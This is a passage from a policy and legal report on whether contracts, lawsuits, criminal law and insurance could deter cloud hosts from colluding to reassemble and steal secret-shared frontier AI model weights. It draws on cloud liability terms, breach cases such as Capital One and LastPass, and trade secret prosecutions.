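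The cap can also be much lower than a year's total spending. AWS counts only fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. If the developer spent $9 billion on machines for training and $1 billion on those that held AWS's share of the weights, AWS could argue for a cap of $1 billion. AWS and Google also count only fees already paid. A host that leaked its share one month into a ten-year contract might have received less than $1 billion, so the cap gives hosts another reason to leak early.

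Each host has its own contract and liability cap. If the developer divided the $10 billion equally among three hosts and two of them pooled their shares of the weights, those two hosts' caps would total about $6.7 billion. The developer would have to prove that each of the two had breached its contract.

The liability caps limit only how much a host must pay. Google's terms still let the developer seek a court order against the host, and AWS's terms let either side go to court to stop misuse of intellectual property. Such an order could keep a host from using the stolen model in its own products, which would remove part of the host's gain.

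### When the host loses its protection

The exceptions matter most for deliberate theft, and the companies' terms differ widely. The table assumes the developer can prove both the leak and its cause.

| Cause of the leak | AWS, US account | AWS, EU account | Google | Microsoft, Customer Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carelessness | Capped | Capped | Capped | Capped |
| Gross negligence | Capped, unless the law overrides the cap | No cap | Capped, unless the law overrides the cap | No cap |
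| Pooling as company policy | Capped, unless the law overrides the cap | No cap | No cap, if pooling infringes a trade secret | No cap |

Where the table lists no cap, the exclusion of lost profits does not apply either, so the developer could claim the full $50 billion. With a 10 percent chance of having to pay, the host would expect to lose $5 billion, just enough to cancel the gain in the example.

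AWS's exception for the EU depends on where the customer's account is. A British customer contracts with the same Luxembourg company as a French one but doesn't get the exception. Google's exception for trade secrets isn't limited by location, and Google's *Regional Modifications* change the liability terms only for Australia and Mexico. But the exception covers only Google's own infringement. If Google merely failed to stop an intruder, it could argue that it had broken a duty of care without infringing anything, so the cap should apply.

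Microsoft's confidentiality exception removes the cap on its liability when it leaks confidential information, unless that information is customer data, meaning anything the customer provides through the online service. A slide deck about a model, handed over during negotiations, could therefore have better protection than the weights stored on Azure. An older Microsoft Customer Agreement, which a Malaysian reseller has kept online, also applies the cap to customer data and has no exception for willful misconduct, so it matters which version a developer signed.

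The newer version also lets Microsoft's staff develop products using whatever they retain in their "unaided memories". An engineer could remember how a developer had arranged a model's layers, though not the model's billions of weights.

None of these exceptions settles what happens when a bribed technician leaks a share. The host would argue that the misconduct was the technician's, not its own. A careful developer would have the contract state that misconduct by the host's employees and subcontractors counts as the host's.

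### When the law overrides a cap

Even if a contract's liability cap has no exception for deliberate wrongdoing, a court may refuse to apply it. AWS's agreement allows for this. In September 2025, AWS revised the agreement's liability section to add references to limits imposed by law.

Google's standard terms place most customers under Californian law. In 2025 the state's supreme court considered a contract manufacturer accused of copying a client's barbecue sauce and trying to sell the copy to the client's main customer. Their contract barred claims for lost profits. The court held that such a clause can't limit damages for willful injury, but can limit damages for a simple breach of contract. A developer would therefore want to sue for theft of a trade secret as well as for breach.

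New York courts won't let a company use a contract to escape liability for intentional wrongdoing, or for gross negligence, which they define as reckless indifference to the rights of others. Two decisions narrow the rule:

- In 1994 the state's highest court interpreted a contract that lifted the cap for "willful acts". It held that a company that abandoned a job out of financial self-interest had not committed such an act, because the phrase meant truly harmful conduct akin to a tort. A host that pooled its share for profit might try the same defense, though theft is a tort in its own right.
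- In 2020 the court held that in a claim for breach of contract, gross negligence defeats only clauses that remove liability completely or reduce it to a nominal sum. A host that still owed $2 billion could argue that this was far from nominal.

English law is more favorable to hosts. A company can't exclude liability for its own fraud, but it can generally limit liability for a deliberate breach or gross negligence if the contract's wording covers it. In *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a security guard deliberately lit a fire that burned down the factory he was supposed to protect. The House of Lords, then the highest court, enforced a clause that protected his employer. A host whose technician had sold a share would cite that case. Under a 1977 statute, liability caps in a company's standard terms must also be reasonable, but this test generally doesn't apply when English law governs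 the contract only because foreign companies chose it.

In Germany, a contract cannot release a party in advance from liability for its own intentional wrongdoing, so a host whose management decided to pool its share could not rely on a liability cap. The civil code lets a company exclude liability for intentional acts by the people it uses to perform the contract, such as a technician, but only in a negotiated contract. German courts generally reject standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

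A developer choosing the contract's governing law therefore faces a trade-off. English law may allow a large agreed sum for pooling shares, but it helps the developer less if the contract caps liability and makes no exception for deliberate breach. German law is fairly good on both points if the host's management decided to leak.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

The amount a company owes for a failure can depend heavily on whether the failure counts as "gross negligence", as a dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars, at most about 2 percent of that loss.

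Delta sued in Georgia, where a liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. It alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer first. It also alleged computer trespass, saying that CrowdStrike had changed Delta's machines even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. In May 2025 a judge allowed the gross negligence claim, the trespass claim and part of a fraud claim to proceed. She was deciding only whether Delta's allegations, if true, would support a case. CrowdStrike maintained that it would win or owe no more than the capped amount.

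Nobody disputed whose update had crashed Delta's computers, whereas a developer would first have to trace the leak to a host and then show that the host had skipped some basic precaution, such as recording who had access to the machines. But the ruling suggests that a host cannot be sure a cap will protect it, and a host facing a $50 billion claim might pay well above the cap to avoid a trial.

### What a frontier developer can negotiate

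A company that spends $10 billion a year is unlikely to accept a cloud host's standard terms. At Google, any separate agreement a customer has signed overrides those terms. Large technology contracts often have three levels of liability: a general cap, a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality or data security, and no cap for fraud or willful misconduct.

The higher cap may add nothing if the contract still excludes lost profits. Suppose the developer in the example negotiates a cap of three years' fees, or $30 billion, for breaches of confidentiality. The developer would recover $30 billion if the contract also lifts the exclusion for such breaches, but otherwise only the same $2 billion as before. The developer could also have the contract define certain losses as direct, such as lost sales over the six months after a leak. The contract should expressly exempt any fixed payment for pooling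 shares, as discussed in the previous section, from both the cap and the exclusions.

Hosts have good reason to resist large liability. If Amazon made a 30 percent profit on $11 billion a year from Anthropic, a single $30 billion claim would equal about nine years of that profit. A host may be more willing to accept unlimited liability for its own deliberate theft, because it controls whether it steals. That concession is also more valuable to a developer worried about collusion.

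Little is public about the liability terms that leading developers have obtained from their hosts. The disclosures discussed earlier from Anthropic's stock market filing cover what Anthropic must pay its hosts, but not what a host would owe Anthropic after a leak. US securities rules let companies black out parts of the contracts they file if those parts are not material to investors and the company treats them as private, and a host that had given one customer unusually generous liability terms would not want its other customers to read them.

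Legislators have not made hosts responsible for protecting weights. Illinois's AI safety law of 2026, for example, puts that duty on the developer. A developer that wants its hosts to share the cost of failing in that duty must get them to agree to it in the contract.

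## Who paid when keys and data held in the cloud were compromised?

Hosts have probably never faced a claim for pooling shares of a model, because developers don't yet seem to split frontier models into shares held by different hosts. The closest evidence of what a cloud provider pays comes from thefts of customers' data and keys. In the best-documented case, a theft from AWS storage in 2019, the bank that rented the storage appears to have paid nearly all of the cost. The password manager LastPass did agree to pay its own customers, but at most about $24 million in the United States. Investigators never found out how hackers stole a powerful key from Microsoft.

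### The bank that paid for a theft from AWS

In March 2019 Paige Thompson copied the personal details of about 98 million Americans from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. She had been an AWS engineer, but she left more than two years before her attacks began and broke in from outside. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), she scanned millions of internet addresses for weakly protected AWS accounts, collected credentials from at least 200 organizations and took data from at least 30 of them.

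Investigators identified her easily because she had sent a security professional private messages about the theft, with links to the data, and the professional alerted Capital One. The bank announced the breach on July 29, four months after the theft. Insurance Journal's *Capital One Investors Wary of Reputational Impact of Data Breach* (2019) reported that Amazon said its cloud had not been compromised and that Capital One blamed an error in its own infrastructure.

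The US bank regulator took a similar view and fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud (OCC, 2020).

People whose data Thompson had taken sued both companies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) counts more than 60 lawsuits. The parties settled for $190 million, or about $1.94 per person, before the judge decided whether either company was liable. One objector called the sum "absurdly low" and too small to punish the companies. The judge replied that settlements are compromises and that wanting to deter future misconduct was no reason to reject the settlement.

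Sources disagree about who paid the $190 million settlement. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, lists $95 million against Amazon, but only because it assumed an equal split. American Banker reported that Capital One agreed to pay it, and Capital One told its investors that its own legal reserve covered it. The bank's accounts are better evidence than an assumption, though they don't rule out a private payment from Amazon. Even $95 million would have been only about ten hours of AWS's 2022 revenue of $80 billion.

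Capital One also spent more than $100 million cleaning up after the breach, according to ORX News. With the fine and the settlement, its published costs come to at least $370 million, or 1.3 percent of its 2019 revenue. The true total was probably higher, since its insurers expected to pay the full $400 million of cover. The bank's account of the litigation mentions no contribution from AWS. Under AWS's standard terms, a customer would struggle to claim one for a mistake in its own settings.

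Official guidelines recommended 14 to 17.5 years in prison for Thompson, but the judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served, plus five years of probation. He conceded that others might risk 100 days in custody for a couple of hundred million dollars. The appeals court threw the sentence out in 2025, partly because he had given deterrence too little weight. At resentencing, the same judge again imposed no further prison time and kept an order to repay $40.7 million, CyberScoop reported. Few engineers could pay that much, so most of the order probably has no deterrent effect.

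### A provider that agreed to pay its customers

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022 an intruder broke into an employee's laptop and copied source code and technical information, according to SC Media. The intruder then obtained a key to the company's cloud storage and copied a backup database. LastPass published a detailed explanation in March 2023.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concluded that poor security at LastPass had exposed the personal data of about 1.6 million British customers. The stolen passwords stayed encrypted, according to the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), because LastPass's system was designed so that the company couldn't read them. But a thief with a copy of a customer's vault can keep guessing its master password indefinitely, and may eventually guess a weak one.

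The 2022 LastPass breach may still have been causing losses more than two years later. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites an independent investigator who found that thieves took $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. LastPass could not recall the copied vaults, just as a developer could not recall copied weights.

Almost three years after LastPass reported the breach, the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) imposed a fine of £1,228,283, only about 77 pence for each affected British customer.

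In the United States, LastPass agreed to pay at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million for stolen cryptocurrency, while denying wrongdoing (Bloomberg Government, *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement*, 2025). The final court hearing was set for July 14, 2026. In Canada, *Proposed settlement of $4M reached in data breach class action* (Khan, 2025) reported a separate deal worth over $4 million.

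The American settlement is a rare public example of a provider agreeing to compensate business customers as well as consumers. But its terms suit small claimants, and a company that had lost millions would recover almost nothing. The LastPass settlement website lists a basic payment of $25, up to $300 for ordinary losses and up to $10,000 for extraordinary ones, all of which can rise or fall with the number of claims. Lawyers can ask for up to 35 percent of the $8.2 million, according to ClaimDepot's *LastPass $24.45 Million Data Security Incident Settlement*.

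### A stolen key and 46 theories

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They got in by forging the digital passes that prove a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. A flaw in Microsoft's software made the key work on business and government accounts as well as consumer ones.

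The official inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that a customer, not Microsoft, had detected the attack. That customer, the State Department, had built its own alarm using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license.

Microsoft then investigated 46 theories about how the key was stolen, including that an insider had taken it when it was created. In September 2023 the company said that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file of memory contents that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. According to BTW Media,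 the public record still doesn't show how they got it.

Microsoft had full access to its own systems and a strong incentive to find an explanation that cleared its staff, yet it could not prove one. If a contract had required payment only on proof that an insider leaked the key, the customers would have collected nothing. A developer that finds its weights on the black market could also be unable to prove that an insider leaked them, and would collect nothing under such a contract.

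The Board identified serious carelessness without solving the theft. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but left it active. That year it stopped replacing keys of this type, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old ones. Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. These findings support Shavell's case for penalizing lapses in care when the harm is hard to trace. A contract that fined a host for leaving an old key active could have been enforced here regardless of who stole the key.

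The Board had no power to fine Microsoft or order it to compensate anyone. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus after this and another intrusion, and Microsoft cut it by about $5.5 million. His total pay still rose that year, to about $79 million.

Oracle's customers had trouble establishing even what had been breached, because Oracle controlled the servers and most of the evidence. In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell data said to come from the login servers of Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that anyone had breached its cloud. In April it told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it said had never been part of that cloud.

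### What each party paid

In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to get into accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyzes other companies' data. The thefts may have exposed as many as 165 of its customers. Much of the known compensation again came from those customers. AT&T agreed to pay $28 million to people whose call records the thieves took, and the retailer Neiman Marcus agreed to pay $3.5 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* concerns only Neiman Marcus, so it does not decide what Snowflake might owe.

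The table separates the known payments by type.

| Case | Type of payment | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Compensation to individuals | Capital One, by most accounts | $190 million |
| Capital One | Regulatory fine | Capital One | $80 million |
| Capital One | Victim's own costs | Capital One | More than $100 million |
| Capital One | Court-ordered restitution | Thompson | $40.7 million owed |
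| LastPass | Compensation to US consumers and businesses | LastPass | $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million (as proposed) |
| LastPass | Compensation to Canadian customers | LastPass | More than $4 million (as proposed) |
| LastPass | Regulatory fine | LastPass | £1.2 million |
| Snowflake | Compensation to individuals | AT&T | $28 million |
| Snowflake | Compensation to individuals | Neiman Marcus | $3.5 million |

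LastPass is the only provider recorded here as paying business customers. Companies can settle such claims privately, through refunds or discounts on later contracts, so the true number of such payments may be higher.

The amounts are small for companies of this size. AT&T's $28 million was about two hours of its revenue. LastPass's payments may have hurt it more, but it is privately owned and doesn't publish its revenue. Duane Morris (2026), a law firm that tracks class actions, put data-breach settlements in the first half of 2026 at $309.7 million. That is about 3 percent of the $10 billion that two hosts might gain from stolen weights in the earlier example.

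A bill as large as Capital One's would not deter hosts who stood to gain even $1 billion by colluding. With a 10 percent chance of having to pay $370 million, they would expect to lose only $37 million.

### Investors and customers as judges

A breach can cost a company more in market value than in court. Capital One's shares fell 6 percent the day after it announced its breach, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). With about 470 million shares, the bank lost roughly $2.7 billion in market value, about seven times its published costs. Some of that fall reflected expected fines and settlements, so the two amounts overlap. The price may also have recovered later or moved for other reasons.

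Amazon's shares fell 0.7 percent that day, which is within their normal daily range. Its cloud customers did not leave in visible numbers either. AWS's revenue grew about 30 percent the next year, from $35 billion to $45 billion. Capital One itself closed its last data center in 2020 and moved the rest of its computing to AWS.

Snowflake's revenue also rose, by 29 percent to $3.6 billion, in the fiscal year that included the thefts. Both companies might have grown faster without the breaches, but any lost business was too small to stop their growth.

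Customers and investors may have been lenient because they blamed weak settings and stolen passwords on the customers. A host that deliberately pooled its share of the weights would have no such excuse. If proof of theft cut the value of a $3 trillion host by 6 percent, its shareholders would lose $180 billion. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $18 billion, more than the $10 billion gain. However, the 6 percent figure is based on one bank's share-price fall on a single day, which is weak evidence, and a host that expected to keep the theft secret would assume a much lower chance of exposure.

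The penalty would also fall mainly on shareholders. Nadella's smaller bonus suggests how little of it might reach the executives who make the decision.

### Breaches that never enter the record

None of these cases involved a provider that turned out to have leaked its customers' secrets on purpose, so they are a better guide to how the law treats careless companies than dishonest ones. A court might award far more against a dishonest provider, and some liability caps would no longer apply.

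The victims also differ from a model developer. Most were individuals with small losses, and some had a right to a fixed payment under privacy law. Californians in the LastPass settlement, for example, can claim $100 under a state statute. A developer would have to prove its loss, but it could be large enough to justify years of litigation.

The most serious gap is that undiscovered thefts can't be counted. Capital One learned of its breach because the thief talked about it. The attack on Microsoft's customers might have gone on longer if the State Department had not bought the more expensive license.

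Records of known thefts don't show how large a penalty is needed to deter theft, because that depends on how many thefts went unnoticed. Suppose investigators have a complete record of five thefts and punished the culprit in each. If five other thefts went unnoticed, the chance of punishment was 50 percent, and a penalty of twice the gain would have been enough to deter. If 95 others went unnoticed, the chance was 5 percent, and the penalty would have had to be 20 times the gain.

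Thefts of weights may be even less likely to become public. Many known breaches came to light because the law requires companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Weights are not normally treated as personal data, so a developer or host that discovered a leak might have to tell only its investors, and only if the leak was serious enough to affect its share price.

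## What do trade secret and espionage laws add?

Hosting contracts limit what a host owes and bind only the companies that signed them. Trade secret law gives a developer a claim against anyone who knowingly takes or uses its weights, including a rival that buys them. In the United States, a court can award up to three times the ordinary damages for a malicious theft, and the people responsible can go to prison. But the developer still has to prove which hosts pooled their shares. In recent cases, courts have overturned a very large award, a foreign company has delayed paying for years, and thieves have received sentences far below the maximum.

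### When weights count as a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let trade secret owners sue under federal law. Under both, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Unlike weights that anyone can download, the weights of a closed frontier model meet the first condition, since customers see only the model's answers.

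Splitting the weights should help meet the second condition, because it keeps them secret even from the companies that run them. Courts don't expect perfect protection. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, went on trial in January 2026 for copying documents about the company's AI supercomputers. His lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the files, since more than 160,000 people could open many of them. The jury convicted him after three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

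The number of people with access is still relevant evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Justices Back New Trial in $2 Billion Secrets Case* (2026) reports that Virginia's supreme court found a new trial necessary in a dispute between the software companies Appian and Pegasystems because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from hearing how many people could legitimately see Appian's secrets. A developer that splits its weights among three hosts but leaves readable copies with a fourth company would therefore have to defend that weaker arrangement too. The developer also needs each host to promise in writing to keep its share confidential.

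A host might argue that its share has no value as a secret because it is random noise on its own. But the statutory definition includes potential value, and a share has that as long as another host can supply the rest. The developer could also avoid the argument by claiming only the weights as its secret and treating the exchange of shares as the way the hosts stole the weights. Courts have apparently not ruled on either approach.

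Publication can end trade secret protection. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. If stolen weights spread as widely, the developer can't stop strangers from using them, though the hosts that leaked them still owe damages. Protection therefore lasts longest when hosts use the weights in private, but the developer is then least likely to discover the misuse.

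### What the developer can claim

Suppose a developer proves that two hosts pooled their shares. It has lost $2 billion in profit, and the hosts have saved $8 billion that they would otherwise have spent developing an equally good model. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer can ask for:

- An injunction, which is a court order to stop using the weights and delete them.
- Its actual loss of $2 billion.
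- The hosts' unjust enrichment of $8 billion, as long as the loss doesn't already include it.
- A reasonable royalty in place of those two sums, based on what a license would have cost.
- Up to twice the compensation on top, or $20 billion, if the theft was willful and malicious.
- In extraordinary circumstances, seizure of the stolen files without any warning to the host.

The owner could receive at most $30 billion plus legal fees. The $8 billion in saved costs is the least certain part, and the $20 billion depends largely on it. Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* explains that federal appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can recover such savings without suffering a corresponding harm. In 2023 the appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million in saved development costs, partly because the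 stolen secrets had kept their value for their owner. A host that had used the weights only inside its own lab would rely on that decision.

Seizure is of limited use because the developer has to say where the files are, and the host may have copies elsewhere. An injunction covers every copy in principle, but the developer can't easily check that the host has obeyed it. According to Faegre Drinker, judges can consider a permanent ban instead of an ongoing royalty if the evidence suggests that the defendant won't comply with the milder order.

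These claims arise from statute, so the developer can seek the lost profits that standard cloud contracts exclude. The contract may still limit what it recovers. Many liability caps cover every claim connected with the service, whatever its legal basis, and a host would argue that it received its share only because of the service. The developer would then need one of the exceptions discussed earlier, for deliberate wrongdoing or trade secrets. A cap generally doesn't protect a buyer that never signed the contract, and it can't limit a criminal fine.

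### Two crimes and their maximum penalties

| | Economic espionage | Theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Required intent | To benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for it, or knowledge that the theft will do so | To benefit someone other than the owner, with intent or knowledge that the theft will injure the owner |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
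| Maximum for an organization, per count | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

The secret's value to an organization includes the research costs it avoided, so the two hosts in the example could face fines of $24 billion between them. Conspiring to commit either crime is also illegal, so hosts that agree to pool their shares and take a step toward doing so have broken the law even if they never rebuild the weights.

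If damages are calculated only from the hosts' gain, the maximum civil and criminal penalties add up to about six times that gain. By Becker's rule, this is enough to deter only if at least one leak in six leads to the full penalties. At one leak in ten, the rate in many of the earlier examples, even the maximum penalties are too small to deter.

Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove economic espionage. He copied 1,255 documents between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He also founded an AI company in China and applied to a talent program run by Shanghai's government. The jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026, according to Reuters'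 *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But the evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state came too late, because it dated from September 2023 or later, months after he had finished copying. Even then, Chhabria thought, Ding only wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Hosts that pooled their shares for commercial reasons and approached a foreign government a year later could raise the same defense, although prosecutors could charge an actual sale to that government separately.

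### Europe and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as US law does. Courts can ban the use of stolen information, order its destruction and award compensation that takes the thief's profits into account. The directive doesn't require multiplied damages, and it leaves criminal penalties to each country.

Chinese law, as written, is tougher. For a malicious and serious theft, a court can set damages at up to five times the owner's loss or the thief's gain, and a thief can go to prison for up to ten years. Theft is also easier to prove, because the defendant has to prove its innocence once the owner shows that it protected the secret, that the defendant had an opportunity to obtain it and that the defendant is using substantially the same information. But a host accused of pooling shares could answer that it had access only to a meaningless share, not to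 the weights.

### A lawsuit against two hosts

A developer that sues in the United States must describe facts that make its accusation plausible before a judge will normally order the hosts to hand over internal records. For example, the developer might have found a model for sale that gives its secret fingerprint answer, or bought a copy of the weights from a broker. If the hosts use the model only in their own labs, the developer will have no such facts to describe, and the judge will probably dismiss the case.

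The developer must then connect the leak to particular hosts. In a 2-of-3 split without marked copies, suppose it can prove that two of the three hosts pooled their shares but not which two. Each host is then two-thirds likely to be guilty. That exceeds the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable based on probability alone. In a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus had forced a driver off the road, and only one company had a license to run buses there. The court said that the mathematical chances were not enough. In practice the probability would also be lower. If there is a 30 percent chance that an intruder or the developer's own staff leaked the weights, each host's probability of guilt falls to about 47 percent.

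Separately marked copies for each pair of hosts would solve most of this problem. Evidence against one host may also be enough to start with, because its records can incriminate the other. The developer could demand emails, access logs, payment records and the training history of the host's own models, and its experts could compare the host's weights with the originals under a confidentiality order. A close match would be nearly conclusive, because two companies that train separately don't end up with the same billions of numbers. But if the host had used the stolen model to train a different one and then deleted the stolen copy, the only evidence left would be the training records.

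A guilty host may also destroy evidence. A US judge can tell the jury to assume that deliberately deleted files would have hurt the party that deleted them, but this helps only if someone notices the deletion.

The developer then has to show that the company, and not just an employee, knew or had reason to know that the weights were stolen. xAI had a similar difficulty when it sued OpenAI in 2025 over secrets that departing engineers had allegedly taken. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it described misconduct by the engineers but not by OpenAI, though the judge allowed xAI to revise it. A company is usually liable for what its staff do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. This rule probably wouldn't cover a technician who sold a share for a bribe.

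Internal messages can settle whether a company knew it was acquiring trade secrets improperly. Pegasystems hired a contractor to obtain information about Appian's software. Appian said that Pegasystems employees called the contractor a spy, named the scheme "Project Crush" and used fake credentials to access the software, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Tosses Appian's $2 Billion Verdict Against Pegasystems* (2024). Pegasystems called it competitive research. In 2022 a jury found the theft willful and malicious and awarded Appian $2.036 billion, but an appeals court later threw out the verdict.

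Appian then lost the award because of how the trial court had handled damages and evidence. In January 2026 Virginia's supreme court confirmed that the case must be retried, as Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Supreme Court Orders New Trial in $2 Billion Trade Secrets Case* explains. The trial judge had required Pegasystems to prove which of its sales were unrelated to the theft. Virginia law puts that burden on the owner of the secret, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Supreme Court Affirms Vacating $2 Billion Jury Verdict* (2026). By that standard, a developer suing Google couldn't cite all of Google's AI revenue and leave Google to prove which part was unrelated to the theft. The developer would have to show how much the stolen weights had added, which is difficult when a host has used them to improve its own model.

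Under federal law, a developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. Hosts therefore can't simply wait for the right to sue to expire, as they might with a bond. Prosecutors generally have five years from the crime itself, so if a theft stays hidden for longer, the developer may still be able to sue after the deadline for prosecution has passed.

### Collecting from a company abroad

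The two US acts apply to conduct abroad if the thief is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone furthers the theft inside the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be covered even if they pooled their shares in Irish data centers. They also own enough in the United States for a court to collect from them. Collecting from a foreign host may be much harder, as Motorola found with Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios.

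Hytera hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files before leaving, and used the material to make nearly identical radios. Motorola sued in 2017 and won in 2020. Hytera no longer disputed its liability on appeal, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). IP Update's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Ltd* reports that the appeals court limited Motorola's copyright damages to US sales but upheld the trade secret award. That award, which included profits from sales abroad, totaled $407.4 million, with $135.8 million in compensation and twice that, the maximum allowed, in punitive damages.

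With copyright damages, interest and costs, the original judgment came to $631.6 million. Hytera had paid $232 million of it, or 37 percent, by July 2026, according to Wolf (2026), *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case*. The courts still have to recalculate the copyright portion. Hytera has also reported owing about $116 million in royalties on newer radios, but it is appealing the order to pay them. Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* reported that in July the appeals judges seemed unsure the order was right.

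The delay had several causes. Hytera's American subsidiaries went bankrupt in 2020. Hytera later filed a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen, and in 2024 a US judge responded by banning its two-way radio sales worldwide and fining it $1 million a day until it withdrew the suit (The Critical Communications Review, 2025). The appeals court then suspended those sanctions (IP Update, *Back in the USA*). In 2025 a judge held Hytera in contempt for selling a subsidiary for €75.5 million while it owed Motorola $489 million (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Wins Contempt Order Over Hytera Subsidiary Sale*).

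Hytera also pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million but refused prosecutors' request for over $290 million in restitution, because Hytera's payments in the civil case offset what it owed (Bott, 2026, *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets*). A developer therefore can't count on receiving criminal restitution on top of civil damages.

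The US government can also impose sanctions, which don't require it to bring the thief to court. It first used a 2023 law on trade secret theft in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian broker and two companies, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. In October it sanctioned Ding's company and four Chinese entities connected with an investment firm, MiraclePlus. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their stock or bonds, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions could discourage investors from funding a startup that buys stolen weights, but they would matter much less to a foreign intelligence agency.

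### Prison for executives

Prison can deter an executive even when a fine on the company would not. The company could offset a personal fine with higher pay, but it can't serve a prison sentence on the executive's behalf.

Actual sentences are often short. Ding faced up to 70 years for the seven theft convictions that remained. In September 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing. Other judges have been harsher. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology, received 46 months for a single count (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area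 Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

The chance of prison is also lower than the chance that the company pays, because prosecutors have to prove an executive's own part in the theft beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose investigators trace one leak in ten to a host, and prosecutors convict the responsible executive in three of ten traced cases. If the sentence is 18 months, the executive's expected prison time is about 16 days per leak. Someone with a career and a reputation to lose may still find a 3 percent chance of conviction unacceptable. Prosecutors can also offer a junior employee a lighter sentence for testifying against the executive.

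Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, was sentenced to 18 months in jail for stealing self-driving car secrets from Google, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He never served the sentence because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

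## Can insurers price and police the custody of weights?

Courts and prosecutors act after a leak, often years later. An insurer that would have to pay for a leak has a reason to inspect a host before the host receives its share of the weights, and to charge more if security is poor. This could make hosts more careful even if nobody can trace most leaks. But insurers rarely pay for a company's own deliberate wrongdoing, and the cover they sell is far less than a leak of frontier weights could cost.

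### How an insurer acts as a regulator

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes control risk better than governments. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute describes how insurers question applicants and sometimes inspect them, as when pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills. Insurers also charge careful customers less. Car insurers, for example, often gave a 20 percent discount for an anti-theft transmitter. After a loss, insurers investigate and can refuse to pay if the customer's application contained an important false statement. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider this cheaper than verifying every application, because the insurer has to look closely only at customers who make a claim.

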